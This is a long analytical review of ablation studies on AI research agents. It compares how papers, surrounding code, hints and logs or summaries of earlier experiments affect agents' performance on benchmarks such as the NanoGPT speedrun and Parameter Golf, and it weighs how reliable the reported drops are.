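The mix of papers also changes with n. One paper contributes 33 of the 85 functions, or 39% of the one-function tasks. Because all the missing functions in a task come from the same paper, this paper accounts for 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. If its code is unusually hard to restore, the pass rate will fall as n rises, even if context has no effect.

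The drop from one function to two is therefore a poor measure of how much agents depend on existing code. A better test would have the agent write one function each time and hide the source of a second function that still runs.

### Hiding the paper or the surrounding code

Kim and colleagues also tested more directly whether reading the paper helped. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the 85 tasks when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it couldn't, a difference of one task. The agent could often work out the function from the surrounding code, and it tended to imitate that code more than it followed the paper. Picking out the relevant passages of the paper in advance didn't help much either.

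Without the paper, GPT-4o's pass rate fell faster as more functions were removed, and reached zero when four were missing. The researchers conclude that the paper matters more when less of the code remains. This makes sense, but the result with four functions missing is weak evidence for it. If GPT-4o's success on each function were independent of the others, we would expect fewer than two passes in 100 tasks even with the paper.

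Taking away the surrounding code did far more damage:

| Code from the repository | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None retrieved | 13.9 |
| Retrieved using a syntax tree, a map of the program's structure | 33.3 |
| In context | 36.1 |
| Retrieved using embeddings | 41.7 |

The paper describes the 36.1% result once as the agent searching for code itself and once as the agent having all the code in the prompt. It also reports that putting all the relevant code in the prompt hurts performance, but gives no separate figure for this. The lead for embeddings is small in either case. All four percentages are consistent with 36 tasks, so the lead would be two tasks. The gap between no code and 36.1% would be eight tasks, which is more convincing.

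When only one function was missing, withholding the surrounding code therefore lowered the score by about 22 points, while withholding the paper lowered it by about one.

AutoExperiment probably overstates how useful existing code is for original research, because its repositories contain code written to work with the missing function. The completion benchmarks that left a function's callers in place also contained such code. An agent working on a new idea would have to rely more on the description.

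Agents also depended on seeing what happened when they ran their code. GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of retrieving context, writing the function once and running the experiment, but 35.3% when it could choose its own actions. The reasoning model o3-mini gained much less, rising from 27.8% to 33.3%. Agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, and 18.6% of runs recovered from a crash and then produced the right results. Error messages probably explain much of GPT-4o's gain, although it could also choose what to read.

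These models are old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The closest recent results come from PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the agent gets a paper and writes all the code. According to *EvoMaster* (2026), OpenAI's Codex scored 49.1% and the EvoMaster system 74.4%. PaperBench Code-Dev gives partial credit for code that matches a rubric, so these scores aren't comparable with AutoExperiment's pass rates. But they do suggest that recent agents can use a paper in place of code better than the 2025 agents could.

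### Hiding the description of an improvement

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) left the code intact and varied how much they told the agent about what to change. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three minutes. Each record comes with its training script, and the researchers made 19 tasks from the steps between consecutive records.

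In each task, the agent starts with the previous record's script and tries to match the next record. It can have no hint, pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary text, a short account in the style of a research paper, or a combination of these. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

Share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

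If the old record was 300 seconds and the new one is 200, an agent that reaches 260 seconds has recovered 40% of the improvement. The agent doesn't have to use the same method as the human contestant.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The table shows the average percentage recovered with hints, across five ways of organizing the agent's search for improvements.

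| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| Text | 20 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Short paper | 16 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Pseudocode and text | 33 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| All three | 36 | 34 | 20 | 23 |

Pseudocode improved o3-mini's results by at least 21 points, much more than either kind of prose did. Adding prose to the pseudocode lowered its average, although its best result with any single search method, 46%, came with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, perhaps because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs, but it improved a lot with all three.

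Even with pseudocode describing the changes that had produced the record, o3-mini missed well over half of the speedup. Most of that shortfall must come from trouble implementing the changes, since the agent already knew what to do. The gain from a hint therefore depends on the agent's ability as well as on the information in the hint. An agent that codes better could gain more from the same pseudocode, and one that can work out the changes itself might not need it.

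More documentation didn't help with one record, which used FlexAttention, a tool released in August 2024 that the models may not have seen in training. When Zhao and colleagues added a guide with usage examples, the share recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

The quality of the starting code mattered a lot. In another test, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build each record on its own previous script instead of the human one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second (compared with 60% when it started from the human script), and none of the third. The agents in BOBA also did much worse when they built on their own earlier work.

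### Newer models without hints

Researchers have since tested much stronger agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. In August 2026, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reported 153 runs on this version. The company gave the agents a script that needed 3,290 steps, but no hints or internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps.

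Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Fable's best run lasted almost nine days, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 scores. Fable had closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours. Even so, an agent can now make substantial progress without a description of the improvement it is trying to match.

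Results on other versions are more modest. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran six agents on the timed contest, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made small but real improvements. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final scripts. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their computing time adjusting settings.

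Agents without hints or internet access could still use what they had learned in training. Prime Intellect found that all the successful changes in its August runs resembled published methods. Some records in the 2025 benchmark may also have been public before the models tested on it finished training.

An earlier experiment suggests that access to other people's latest work still helps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read other contestants' public code. Opus got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, both better than a human baseline of 2,990. Both final scripts used Contra-Muon, an optimizer Opus had found in another contestant's submission after a restart. When the instructions required new ideas instead, neither agent improved on the baseline.

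GPT-5.5's result was 2,950 steps with access to that code in May and 3,234 steps without it in August. The missing code may not explain the whole 284-step difference, because the May agents also had help from staff, each other's earlier work and far more computing time.

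## Research agents deprived of earlier experiment results

Prime Intellect's May and August runs differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of experiment history. Other researchers have changed only the history, removing all or part of it from an agent that normally uses it.

Before each new experiment, the harness usually puts part of the record of earlier attempts in the prompt, and the agent can often search the rest. The agent uses the record to decide which version of the code to build on, which ideas to drop and which failures to repair.

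### Removing the record and keeping the best code

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their ablation in the most detail, in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. Their agents ran Claude Opus 4.7 and worked on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model whose code and trained model together fit in 16 MB. Training and evaluation may each take up to 600 seconds on eight GPUs. The score, in bits per byte, measures how badly the model predicts new text, so lower is better. The agents started from a public record of 1.0810.

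Ten agents worked in parallel, each with its own specialty, such as the model's architecture or its optimizer. They shared a single record of all trials. A typical entry shows that the architecture agent tried a new form of attention in trial 46, that the result was 0.0007 worse than the best so far, and that the harness discarded the change.

For the ablation, the researchers closed three routes to this record:

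- They removed the leaderboard, the summary of earlier ideas and the list of the ten latest trials from the prompt.
- They took away the tools for opening and comparing the code of earlier experiments.
- They blocked shell commands that read the log files. In the normal run, 57.9% of the shell commands they could analyze had read those files, so the first two steps would have achieved little on their own.

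The agents had no account of what had happened in earlier sessions, but they still had the best code so far, its score, their instructions and some background notes on the contest. They also saw the result of any trial they had just submitted, and could occasionally follow up on it in the same session.

The researchers compared this setup with three others that kept the record, running each for 200 trials:

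| Agents | Record of earlier trials | Improvements found | Best score | Trials over the evaluation time limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Yes | 16 | 1.0731 | 19.0 |
| Ten identical agents | Yes | 10 | 1.0745 | 59.0 |
| One agent | Yes | 14 | 1.0754 | – |
| Ten specialists | No | 3 | 1.0774 | 61.5 |

Withholding the record reduced the specialists' improvement over the starting script by about 54%. They lowered the score by 0.0079 with the record and by 0.0036 without it. The best scores in the two conditions differ by only 0.4%, but the starting script was already very good, so improvement over it is the better comparison. Without the record, the specialists found their last improvement in trial 75 and none in the next 125 trials.

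Ning and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the agents not knowing that the best script already used nearly all of the 600 seconds allowed for evaluation. Only the list of recent trials showed this, and without it the agents kept proposing changes that made the script too slow.

That explanation is incomplete, because the ten identical agents had the full record and exceeded the limit almost as often, yet still found ten improvements. Among trials that stayed within the evaluation limit, about 12% of theirs were improvements, compared with 10% for the specialists with the record and 4% for the specialists without it. So the record must have helped the agents choose better experiments as well as faster ones.

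The agents' proposals were almost as varied without the record as with it. Ning and colleagues grouped the proposals by wording and calculated an effective number of different ideas, which is lower when a few ideas account for many of the proposals. This number was 122 without the record and 135 with it, and 2% of the proposals were near-duplicates in both cases. The agents' specialties probably limited repetition, since an agent working on the optimizer would rarely repeat an idea about architecture. Grouping by wording can also count the same idea twice when it is described differently.

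### The best code as compressed history

The specialists without a record could still improve the script because it contained every change the harness had accepted. A new agent can build on those changes without knowing who made them or when. The starting script also contained the successful ideas behind the public record. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation couldn't remove this information, because an agent that improves code needs some code to edit.

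The 54% loss is therefore the effect of withholding nearly everything except the successes. An agent that had to start every experiment from the original script would probably lose far more. In terms of the billing example, the best code is a second source of some of the same information, and the agent still had access to it.

But most experiments fail, and the best code contains very little about the ones that did. Ning and colleagues also ran their agents for longer on Parameter Golf and two other tasks, and only 45 of the 1,197 trials in those runs improved on the best result so far. The code doesn't show which ideas the agents had already rejected, why they rejected them, or how close those ideas came to working.

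The result of a trial that narrowly fails can be especially useful. In the long Parameter Golf run, trial 587 added a term to the training objective during evaluation. It scored well, but the harness rejected the submission because it was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. In trial 596, an agent kept the idea, saved space elsewhere and set a new best score.

Something similar happened in a task to train an image classifier as quickly as possible with at least 96% accuracy. Trial 60 took 25.17 seconds, compared with 26.36 for the original program, but reached only 95.956% accuracy. In trial 70, an agent kept the same settings but shortened the warm-up, the period at the start when training speeds up gradually, and the program reached 96.008% in 25.15 seconds. An agent that saw only the best accepted code would have had no sign that either idea was nearly good enough.

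A company that restricted access to its experiment logs but shared its best training script would therefore hide its failures and near misses while revealing every change that worked.

### Ablations of other research agents

Three other groups removed history from their own agents and gave figures for the result.

*Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (Haji, Delarosa Quiros and Najafirad, 2026) presents MEMOIR, an agent that writes programs for planning problems such as scheduling aircraft landings and packing containers. MEMOIR gets 16 test runs per problem and usually divides them among about four branches, each developing one design. Its branch memory holds the details of every attempt in the current branch. Its global memory holds a summary of each finished branch that describes the design, what went wrong and what to avoid, in about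 272 tokens on average. The score measures how close a program's solutions come to the best known ones, and a solution that breaks the rules scores zero.

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the machine-learning site Kaggle. The agent tries to reach a score that would have earned a medal. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 12 hours and one GPU per competition. When a branch of its search stops improving, the agent reviews that branch's latest steps. It looks up similar plans and errors in a separate memory that covers the whole search.

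*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a machine learning question from first experiments to a written paper. Before a large experiment, it looks up earlier results from the same project and decides whether the idea is worth testing. If those results aren't enough to decide, it runs a pilot experiment of up to two minutes. A language model grades the code, whether the experiments ran, and whether the results support the conclusions.

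The table shows what happened when the researchers removed history:

| Study | History removed | Tasks | Measure | Full system | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | All records of earlier trials | 1 | Improvement in bits per byte | 0.0079 | 0.0036 |
| Wei and colleagues | All earlier experiments | 25 | Overall grade (0 to 1) | 0.674 | 0.506 |
| Haji and colleagues | Attempts in the current branch | 7 | Average score (%) | 73.0 | 60.9 |
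| Haji and colleagues | Failed attempts in the current branch | 7 | Average score (%) | 73.0 | 64.6 |
| Haji and colleagues | Summaries of earlier branches | 7 | Average score (%) | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| Du and colleagues | Review of the branch's latest steps | 9 | Medal rate (%) | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Du and colleagues | Memory of the whole search | 9 | Medal rate (%) | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| Du and colleagues | Memory of the whole search and prepared notes | 22 | Medal rate (%) | 81.8 | 68.2 |

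Removing history lowered performance in every case, as expected, but the measures differ too much to rank the systems by how much they depend on it. A medal, for example, requires crossing a threshold, so a small change in a model's accuracy can gain or lose one.

In the study by Wei and colleagues, removing history lowered the grade more than removing any other component. The grade fell to 0.565 without pilot experiments, but only to 0.649 when the agent kept its raw records and lost the lessons drawn from them, so most of the benefit came from the records themselves.

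For the last row of the table, Du and colleagues removed both the agent's memory of the search and a prepared set of notes on which models suit which kinds of task. In the nine-task test, removing only the notes lowered the medal rate to 44.4%, the same as removing only the memory. Losing the notes may therefore account for much of the drop on the 22 tasks.

### Recent steps and results from other branches

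In both MEMOIR and MLEvolve, losing the history of the current branch caused the largest fall in the main measure. This makes sense because the latest attempts are usually the most relevant to the next one.

However, the MLEvolve result depends heavily on the choice of measure. On nine tasks, a medal rate of 66.7% is six medals and 33.3% is three. Du and colleagues also report the average share of human competitors that the agent beat, which fell from 82.4% to 75.0% without the review of the agent's latest steps and to 73.6% without the memory of the whole search. The results on these nine tasks therefore don't show which kind of history matters more.

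The 12-point drop in MEMOIR combines two effects, because an agent without branch memory loses both the record of earlier attempts and the feedback from the program it is currently trying to improve. An agent can hardly fix a program if it doesn't know that the program broke a weight limit. On a container-packing problem with such limits, the share of valid solutions fell from 100% to 41%.

The 6.8-point drop without global memory comes mostly from one problem, planning delivery routes over several days, where the score fell from 86.9% to 52.0%. On the other six problems, scores fell by about 2 points on average. The share of valid solutions to the delivery problem always changes in steps of 20%, which suggests the test had only five cases. If so, a single invalid answer could lower the score by up to 20 points.

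Haji and colleagues also put the details of every branch and the summaries into one shared memory. The average score fell by 8.5 points, slightly more than it did without any global memory. Details from other designs may have distracted the agent, much as irrelevant code did in the long-prompt experiments.

Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, add evidence that results from other branches help. Their agent also enters Kaggle competitions. After each successful run, it compares the new program with the best one so far and writes a short lesson about which change made the difference, keeping the 30 latest lessons in memory. The researchers removed this memory on the 22 competitions that Du and colleagues used, and describe the drop in performance as drastic. The gaps between the full system and the reduced versions were wider on another test set of ten medium and ten hard competitions.

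With its memory, the agent used earlier lessons in 65.8% of its solutions. Of the lessons about solutions that it used, 63% came from a different branch. Information therefore moved between branches, but these figures don't measure how much it helped. The researchers had told the agent to cite the lessons it applied, and it may have cited some it didn't need.

### What failed attempts are worth

Only one of these ablations removes just the failed attempts. Haji and colleagues kept the branch memory but left out every program that had crashed or produced an invalid solution, along with the analysis of what went wrong. The average score fell by 8.4 points, more than when they removed all summaries of earlier branches. The drop was also more even across problems, with lower scores on six of the seven and no change on the seventh.

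In the crew scheduling problem, the share of valid solutions fell from 90% to 62% when the agent couldn't see its failures. This may be because a failure often rules out a whole group of programs. If a crew schedule is invalid because one person has to work too many hours, that limit applies to every later design.

Some of the drop may have another cause, though. MEMOIR normally repairs a broken program by starting from a failed attempt and its analysis. If removing failures from memory also interfered with this step, the agent would have had trouble fixing its current program as well as avoiding old mistakes.

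Agents can also learn from programs that work but don't improve the score. In one Kaggle competition on detecting cancer in tissue images, the MARS agent combined two models and scored 0.976, below the 0.982 that one of them had scored alone. It concluded that the weaker model, which needed more training, had diluted the better one's predictions. It then recorded a lesson against simply averaging models of such different quality, a warning that the best program so far would not have contained.

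Chen and colleagues had another language model check such explanations in all 3,611 lessons about solutions. It judged that 88% of the lessons had correctly identified the change responsible. The researchers checked 20 lessons themselves and agreed with 90% of them. That still leaves hundreds of lessons with a wrong explanation, which could steer the agent away from a good idea.

Having a record of failures doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn from them. In the Parameter Golf experiment, the single agent spent 35 of its 200 trials on one group of similar ideas, and 32 of these crashed before training began. To discourage this, Ning and colleagues' harness gives each specialist a short list of ideas that have already failed. After a crash, it also passes on the error message and the line of code where it happened, because the next agent couldn't work out what to avoid from the word "crashed"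 alone.

History can also make an agent too conservative, and some designers leave it out on purpose. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs over many generations. When CodeEvolve refines a good program, it includes several of the earlier versions that led to it in the prompt. It omits these versions when looking for new strategies, so that the model doesn't just continue in the same direction. The prompt still includes the current program and a few others for inspiration. The researchers conclude from their ablations that CodeEvolve's results depend more on how its parts work together than on any one part.

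### How reliable the drops are

In Parameter Golf, 200 trials can take more than 500 GPU-hours, and Ning and colleagues ran each condition only once. The runs with and without the record produced 19 improvements in total, split 16 to 3. If each improvement had been equally likely to occur in either run, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.4%. But that calculation treats the improvements as independent, and each one changes the code that later agents work on, so one unlucky early change could hold back everything that follows. Ning and colleagues also didn't repeat the ablation on their other two tasks.

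The medal counts in MLEvolve are weaker evidence. Removing memory on the 22 competitions lowered the number of medals from 18 to 15. Even if the reduced agent won no medal that the full agent missed, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. However, the full system's average over three runs implies that it won 18, 18 and 17 medals on these competitions, so the fall to 15 is larger than the differences between those runs. The largest drop in the nine-task test was also three medals.

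Haji and colleagues ran the full version of MEMOIR three times on four of the seven problems, and its average score varied by only about 1 point, far less than the drops of 7 to 12 points. But they don't report repeating the ablations, and the versions with less memory may vary more from run to run, as the agents they compared with MEMOIR did. Wei and colleagues repeated only the full system, on one topic, where the grade ranged from about 0.68 to 0.77 over four runs. An average over 25 topics should vary much less than that, so the drop of 0.168 is probably real.

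A more serious concern is that all these researchers tested systems they had designed around memory. An agent whose instructions and search method assume a record may do worse without it than an agent designed to work without one. The study by Wei and colleagues provides weak evidence of this. Without history, their agent's grade for writing code fell from 0.911 to 0.671, below all three rival systems they tested, which scored between 0.712 and 0.958 with the same underlying model. The rivals also use earlier attempts in their own ways, but part of the drop may still come from removing a library that the agent was built to rely on.

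MEMOIR held up better without its branch memory. It still scored 60.9%, more than four of the five rival agents, which scored between 53.3% and 57.9%. The fifth, FunSearch, scored 65.7% by repeatedly generating new programs from its highest-scoring ones. A good set of earlier programs may therefore replace much of what an agent would learn from written notes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because MEMOIR used a stronger model than most of its rivals to analyze its results.

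The choice of tasks probably makes history look more important than it would be in some other kinds of research. In Parameter Golf and the planning problems, an agent keeps revising a program for the same goal, and an automatic score soon shows whether each change helped, so earlier attempts are directly relevant to the next one. A researcher who moves between unrelated questions or waits months for results would get less from the record. Wei and colleagues come closest to open-ended research, but even their agent starts each topic with an empty library and learns only from experiments on that topic.

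## Scores, summaries or full logs of past experiments

The record of earlier experiments can be a table of scores, a paragraph about each attempt, or a log of every command, output and error message. Most ablations of research agents removed all or part of the record rather than changing its form, so they don't show which form the agents needed. However, Wei and colleagues' agent performed almost as well when it kept its raw records but lost the lessons drawn from them. The form affects how much text there is to process, because full logs can be enormous. It also affects access, since a company might share a table of scores but not the logs behind it.

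### Scores and code, with and without traces

The largest measured difference comes from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, March 2026), in which Claude Code running Opus 4.6 improved the harness of another model, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B had to sort texts into categories, for example by naming the criminal charge that fits a case description. It received labeled examples one at a time, and its harness, a single Python file, selected which ones to store and show the model later.

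In each of 20 rounds, the improving agent searched a folder of earlier harnesses and their results, then wrote two new harnesses. A separate program tested them and saved the results in the same folder.

The researchers varied what the folder contained. Execution traces are detailed records of a run, including the prompts, the model's answers and any changes to its stored examples. The top row of the table comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, where the agent made each attempt independently.

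| Record of earlier attempts | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Scores and code | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores, code and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Scores, code and execution traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The median harness built with traces beat the best harness from any other condition. Without traces, scores and code apparently didn't help, since the results were no better than those of independent attempts. Summaries didn't help either, much as short summaries of source code failed to replace the code. A language model wrote the summaries before anyone knew what information the improving agent would need, so they could easily have left out the useful details.

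The 15-point gap is less certain than 40 harnesses per condition would suggest because the harnesses can build on one another, like the improvements in Parameter Golf. The accuracies were also measured on the same examples whose traces the agent read during the search. The selected harness scored 48.6% on new texts, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, so the improvement wasn't just overfitting. But the researchers don't report scores on new texts for the conditions without traces.

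### What a trace adds to a score

A score of zero can mean that an agent didn't know how to do a task, or that it did the task but failed to finish properly. Lee, Nair and colleagues found the second kind of failure while improving a harness for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command line.

In the starting harness, an agent that declared a task complete received a checklist and had to declare completion again. If it ran any command to check its work, the first declaration was canceled, and the next declaration only brought the checklist back. On one web server setup task, agents had effectively solved the problem but then went through 30 to 60 more steps in this loop. The improving agent could see the loop in the traces.

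The starting harness passed 64.4% of the tasks, and the first two revisions passed 58.9% and 57.8%. These revisions fixed different bugs, but both also added instructions to clean up files. The improving agent concluded that these instructions made agents delete things they still needed. It removed them, but the next version still passed only 63.3%, and three more attempts also fell short of the starting score. The seventh revision, the best of the run, didn't change the completion procedure and instead gave agents a list of the available files and software at the start of each task.

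The agent needed both the traces and the history of its revisions to identify the harmful instructions. The traces recorded what agents had done, and the revision history let it compare the two failed versions to find what they had in common. It read a median of 82 files in each round, of which 41% were code, 40% traces and only 6% scores or score summaries.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of diagnosis in model training. Its agent, ReASearch, had five minutes per experiment to train an image classifier and was stuck at 65.75% accuracy. From the time per training step, it calculated that only 60 to 100 passes through the data would fit in five minutes. The program was set to lower the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) gradually over 200 passes, so training always stopped while the rate was still high. The agent could not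 have found this mismatch from the accuracy score alone. Changing the setting to 100 passes raised accuracy to 79.86%.

### Traces and the history of revisions

In *EMHO*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed traces and revision history separately. Their system improves the harness of an agent that moves through simulated rooms to reach objects. The same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model controls the agent's movements and revises the harness over ten rounds. The counts in the last column assume 30 episodes, which is consistent with the percentages in the paper.

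| Record available when revising the harness | Success (%) | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and revision history | 76.7 | 23 of 30 |
| Revision history only | 70.0 | 21 of 30 |
| Traces only | 66.7 | 20 of 30 |
| Current harness and its score | 63.3 | 19 of 30 |
| Starting harness, before any revision | 60.0 | 18 of 30 |

The order makes sense, but the differences are tiny. Removing the traces cost two episodes and removing the revision history cost three, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Even the gap between the full record and the score alone is only four episodes. If the full version succeeded on every episode that the score-only version did, plus four others, the exact McNemar test would give

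p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

This is the lowest value the counts allow. The results also come from the episodes used to improve the harness. In several other runs, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that scores on those episodes held steady or kept rising while scores on new episodes leveled off or fell.

### A complete log and a short notebook

In these two systems, the agent has to find its own way through a large store of records. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LabBook*, published in October 2026, added a short notebook that the agent rewrites after every attempt. The agent writes programs for problems such as packing circles into a square or planning delivery routes. Each attempt has four steps:

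1. The harness gives the agent the task, the latest program and its result, the notebook, and the best score so far with the number of the attempt that reached it.
2. The agent can make up to five look-ups in the complete log. It can ask for a list of all scores, the full program from a numbered attempt, or the full feedback on that attempt.
3. The agent writes a new program and a new version of the notebook.
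4. The harness runs the program and adds the code and result to the log, which the agent can read but not change.

On nine varied tasks, the log was between 461 and 1,451 kilobytes after 50 attempts, while the notebook was at most 2.6 kilobytes, about a page of text. The notebook lists the main approaches, what the agent learned from each, and what it might try next.

Yuan, Ye and colleagues then tested versions of this system with parts removed, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and 30 attempts on each of the nine tasks. A score of 1 means a version matched the best result any version achieved on that task.

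| History available to the agent | Average score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and look-ups | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Look-ups, with the notebook erased after each attempt | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Every earlier program and result in the prompt | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notebook and the top-scoring attempt | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notebook, without look-ups | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| None | 0.873 | $0.118 |

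The average fell by about 9 points when the agent lost access to the log and by about 2 when it lost the notebook. With the entire history in its prompt, the agent had all the same evidence but did worse than when it chose what to read, at more than twice the cost.

Part of the 9-point loss comes from losing good code rather than knowledge of past experiments. Without look-ups, the agent saw only its latest program. If that program was bad, the agent had to rebuild the best one from a page of notes. Always giving the agent the top-scoring attempt recovered about 3.5 of the 9 points. The other 5.7 came from letting it choose among all attempts. Agents lost different things in the two experiments, because those in the Parameter Golf ablation always kept the best script.

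Two tasks also account for most of the loss. Without look-ups, the score fell from 0.945 to about 0.633 on a geometry problem and from 0.994 to 0.667 on delivery routes. The published figures imply that on the other seven tasks, the agent averaged 0.973 with only the notebook and 0.959 with the entire history in its prompt. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

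The low cost of look-ups depends partly on the provider. Each look-up adds to a prompt that the model has already processed, and DeepSeek charges only 2% of the normal price for the repeated part. Qwen's provider gave no such discount, and LabBook with Qwen cost $0.82 on the circle-packing task, about twice as much as any of the three rival systems.

### Returning to attempt 33

A longer run on the geometry problem shows how the notebook and the log work together. The task is to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible relative to the area the points enclose.

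The agent's fifth program crashed because it supplied nine limits for ten variables. The agent recorded this in the notebook as a programming mistake and noted that the idea was still untested. The next program corrected the mistake and raised the best score from 0.883 to 0.894. A log that recorded only a score of zero could have led the agent to abandon the idea.

Attempt 33 scored 0.9452, and none of the next 43 attempts beat it. By attempt 50, the notebook listed attempt 33 as "the anchor" and included an explanation of why several later programs had done worse. They had added new search methods that used up the time limit before the original ones could finish.

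At attempt 77, the agent looked up the code from attempt 33, kept its main procedure and added two new search techniques. This produced a new best score of 0.9473, an improvement of only about 0.2%. The agent needed the notebook to identify which attempt was worth returning to, and the log to retrieve the working program, which a short note could not have reproduced.

### Choosing what to read

Exact records seem most useful when the agent can choose among them, and summaries are most useful for helping it choose. This explains why summaries could fail in *Meta-Harness*, where they replaced the traces, and still help in LabBook, where the agent could check the original record whenever its notes were too brief.

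*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments that involve real training. The agent writes reward functions, which are formulas that score the behavior of a simulated robot or other controller during training. Testing each formula means training a new controller, which took from nine minutes to over two hours on average, depending on the task. A log records each formula's code, score, training curves and error messages, and the agent keeps its own notes on what went wrong and what to try.

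On all four tasks tested, removing the log hurt performance more than removing the notes. Two automatic methods of choosing records for the agent usually hurt performance less than removing the log, but they still limited the results. Older search systems are even more selective. In one run with a conventional search rule, 79% of the attempts never had their code, training curves or errors reused in a later prompt.

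With this much freedom to read, the agent used about 177,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 3,400 to 19,200 for the conventional systems. When each attempt requires an hour of training, the extra tokens may be worth using to avoid a few bad experiments.

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that an agent whose results have stopped improving is unlikely to realize that it needs to check its history. Their harness, ReASearch, therefore shows the model the best result, the last 20 experiments, the agent's lessons and a warning about lack of progress at every turn. They compared it with Claude Code, which had equivalent instructions and the same underlying model but had to look up most of this information itself. ReASearch reached 84.0% accuracy on the image task, compared with 78.6% for Claude Code, but the two were equally good at improving a small language model. The researchers attribute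 the advantage to showing the history every turn, but they didn't test this separately, and the two harnesses also have different tools.

### Where the results conflict

Detailed records don't always improve results much. In *AReaL-TIK* (2026), an agent made GPU programs 2.52 times as fast with its full history and 2.50 times as fast without it, averaged over five trials. Removing detailed measurements of each program's performance lowered the speedup only slightly, to between 2.44 and 2.46 times. The agent without history still had the best program so far and a detailed report on it, which may have been all it needed. The history mainly reduced token use, from 10 million to 7 million.

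More detail can even be harmful. ReASearch also improves the instructions given to other models, and one test of this used problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The agent could see full answers to the training problems but only an overall score on a separate validation set. When Li, Liu and colleagues let it see the validation answers too, accuracy on new problems fell from 52% to about 50%, which they attribute to overfitting. The drop is small, but it suggests that scores on new texts would be useful for all the conditions in *Meta-Harness*. Removing the agent's memory lowered accuracy more, to 49.3% on AIME and from 53.3% to 48.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.

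The best form of history also depends on how the agent searches. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) compared several kinds of memory across repeated attempts at the same task, such as answering a question from a database. Written reflections on earlier attempts raised accuracy in all seven comparisons, but the increase was statistically significant in only two, both with a method that explores a branching tree of possible actions. Lists of facts taken from earlier attempts, such as the location of a file, had no clear effect on accuracy but shortened the attempts by 19% to 26% on some tasks.

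### When the recorded scores are noisy

In most of LabBook's tasks, running the same program again should give nearly the same score, so the agent can trust a single entry in the log. Training runs are less predictable because the same script can score higher or lower depending on the random numbers it starts with, so a log may record a lucky score as progress. Yuan, Ye and colleagues leave noisy experiments to future work.

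The language-model results from ReASearch give a sense of the size of the problem. The original training script scored 0.998 ± 0.006 bits per byte, where lower is better, and the agent improved this to 0.976 on average. If 0.006 is the standard deviation between runs, then among 40 equally good scripts, the best score would typically beat the average by

2.16 × 0.006 ≈ 0.013

The factor 2.16 is the expected distance, in standard deviations, between the average and the best of 40 draws from a normal distribution. Luck alone could therefore produce an apparent gain more than half as large as the agent's 0.022.

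False scores can still affect an agent's decisions after it has seen real results. *ReplayLens* (2026) gave an agent the results of eight machine-learning experiments, but in some runs reassigned the scores among them. The agent then ran three new experiments, saw their real results, and submitted a final design. The altered scores changed both the first experiment it ran and its final design.

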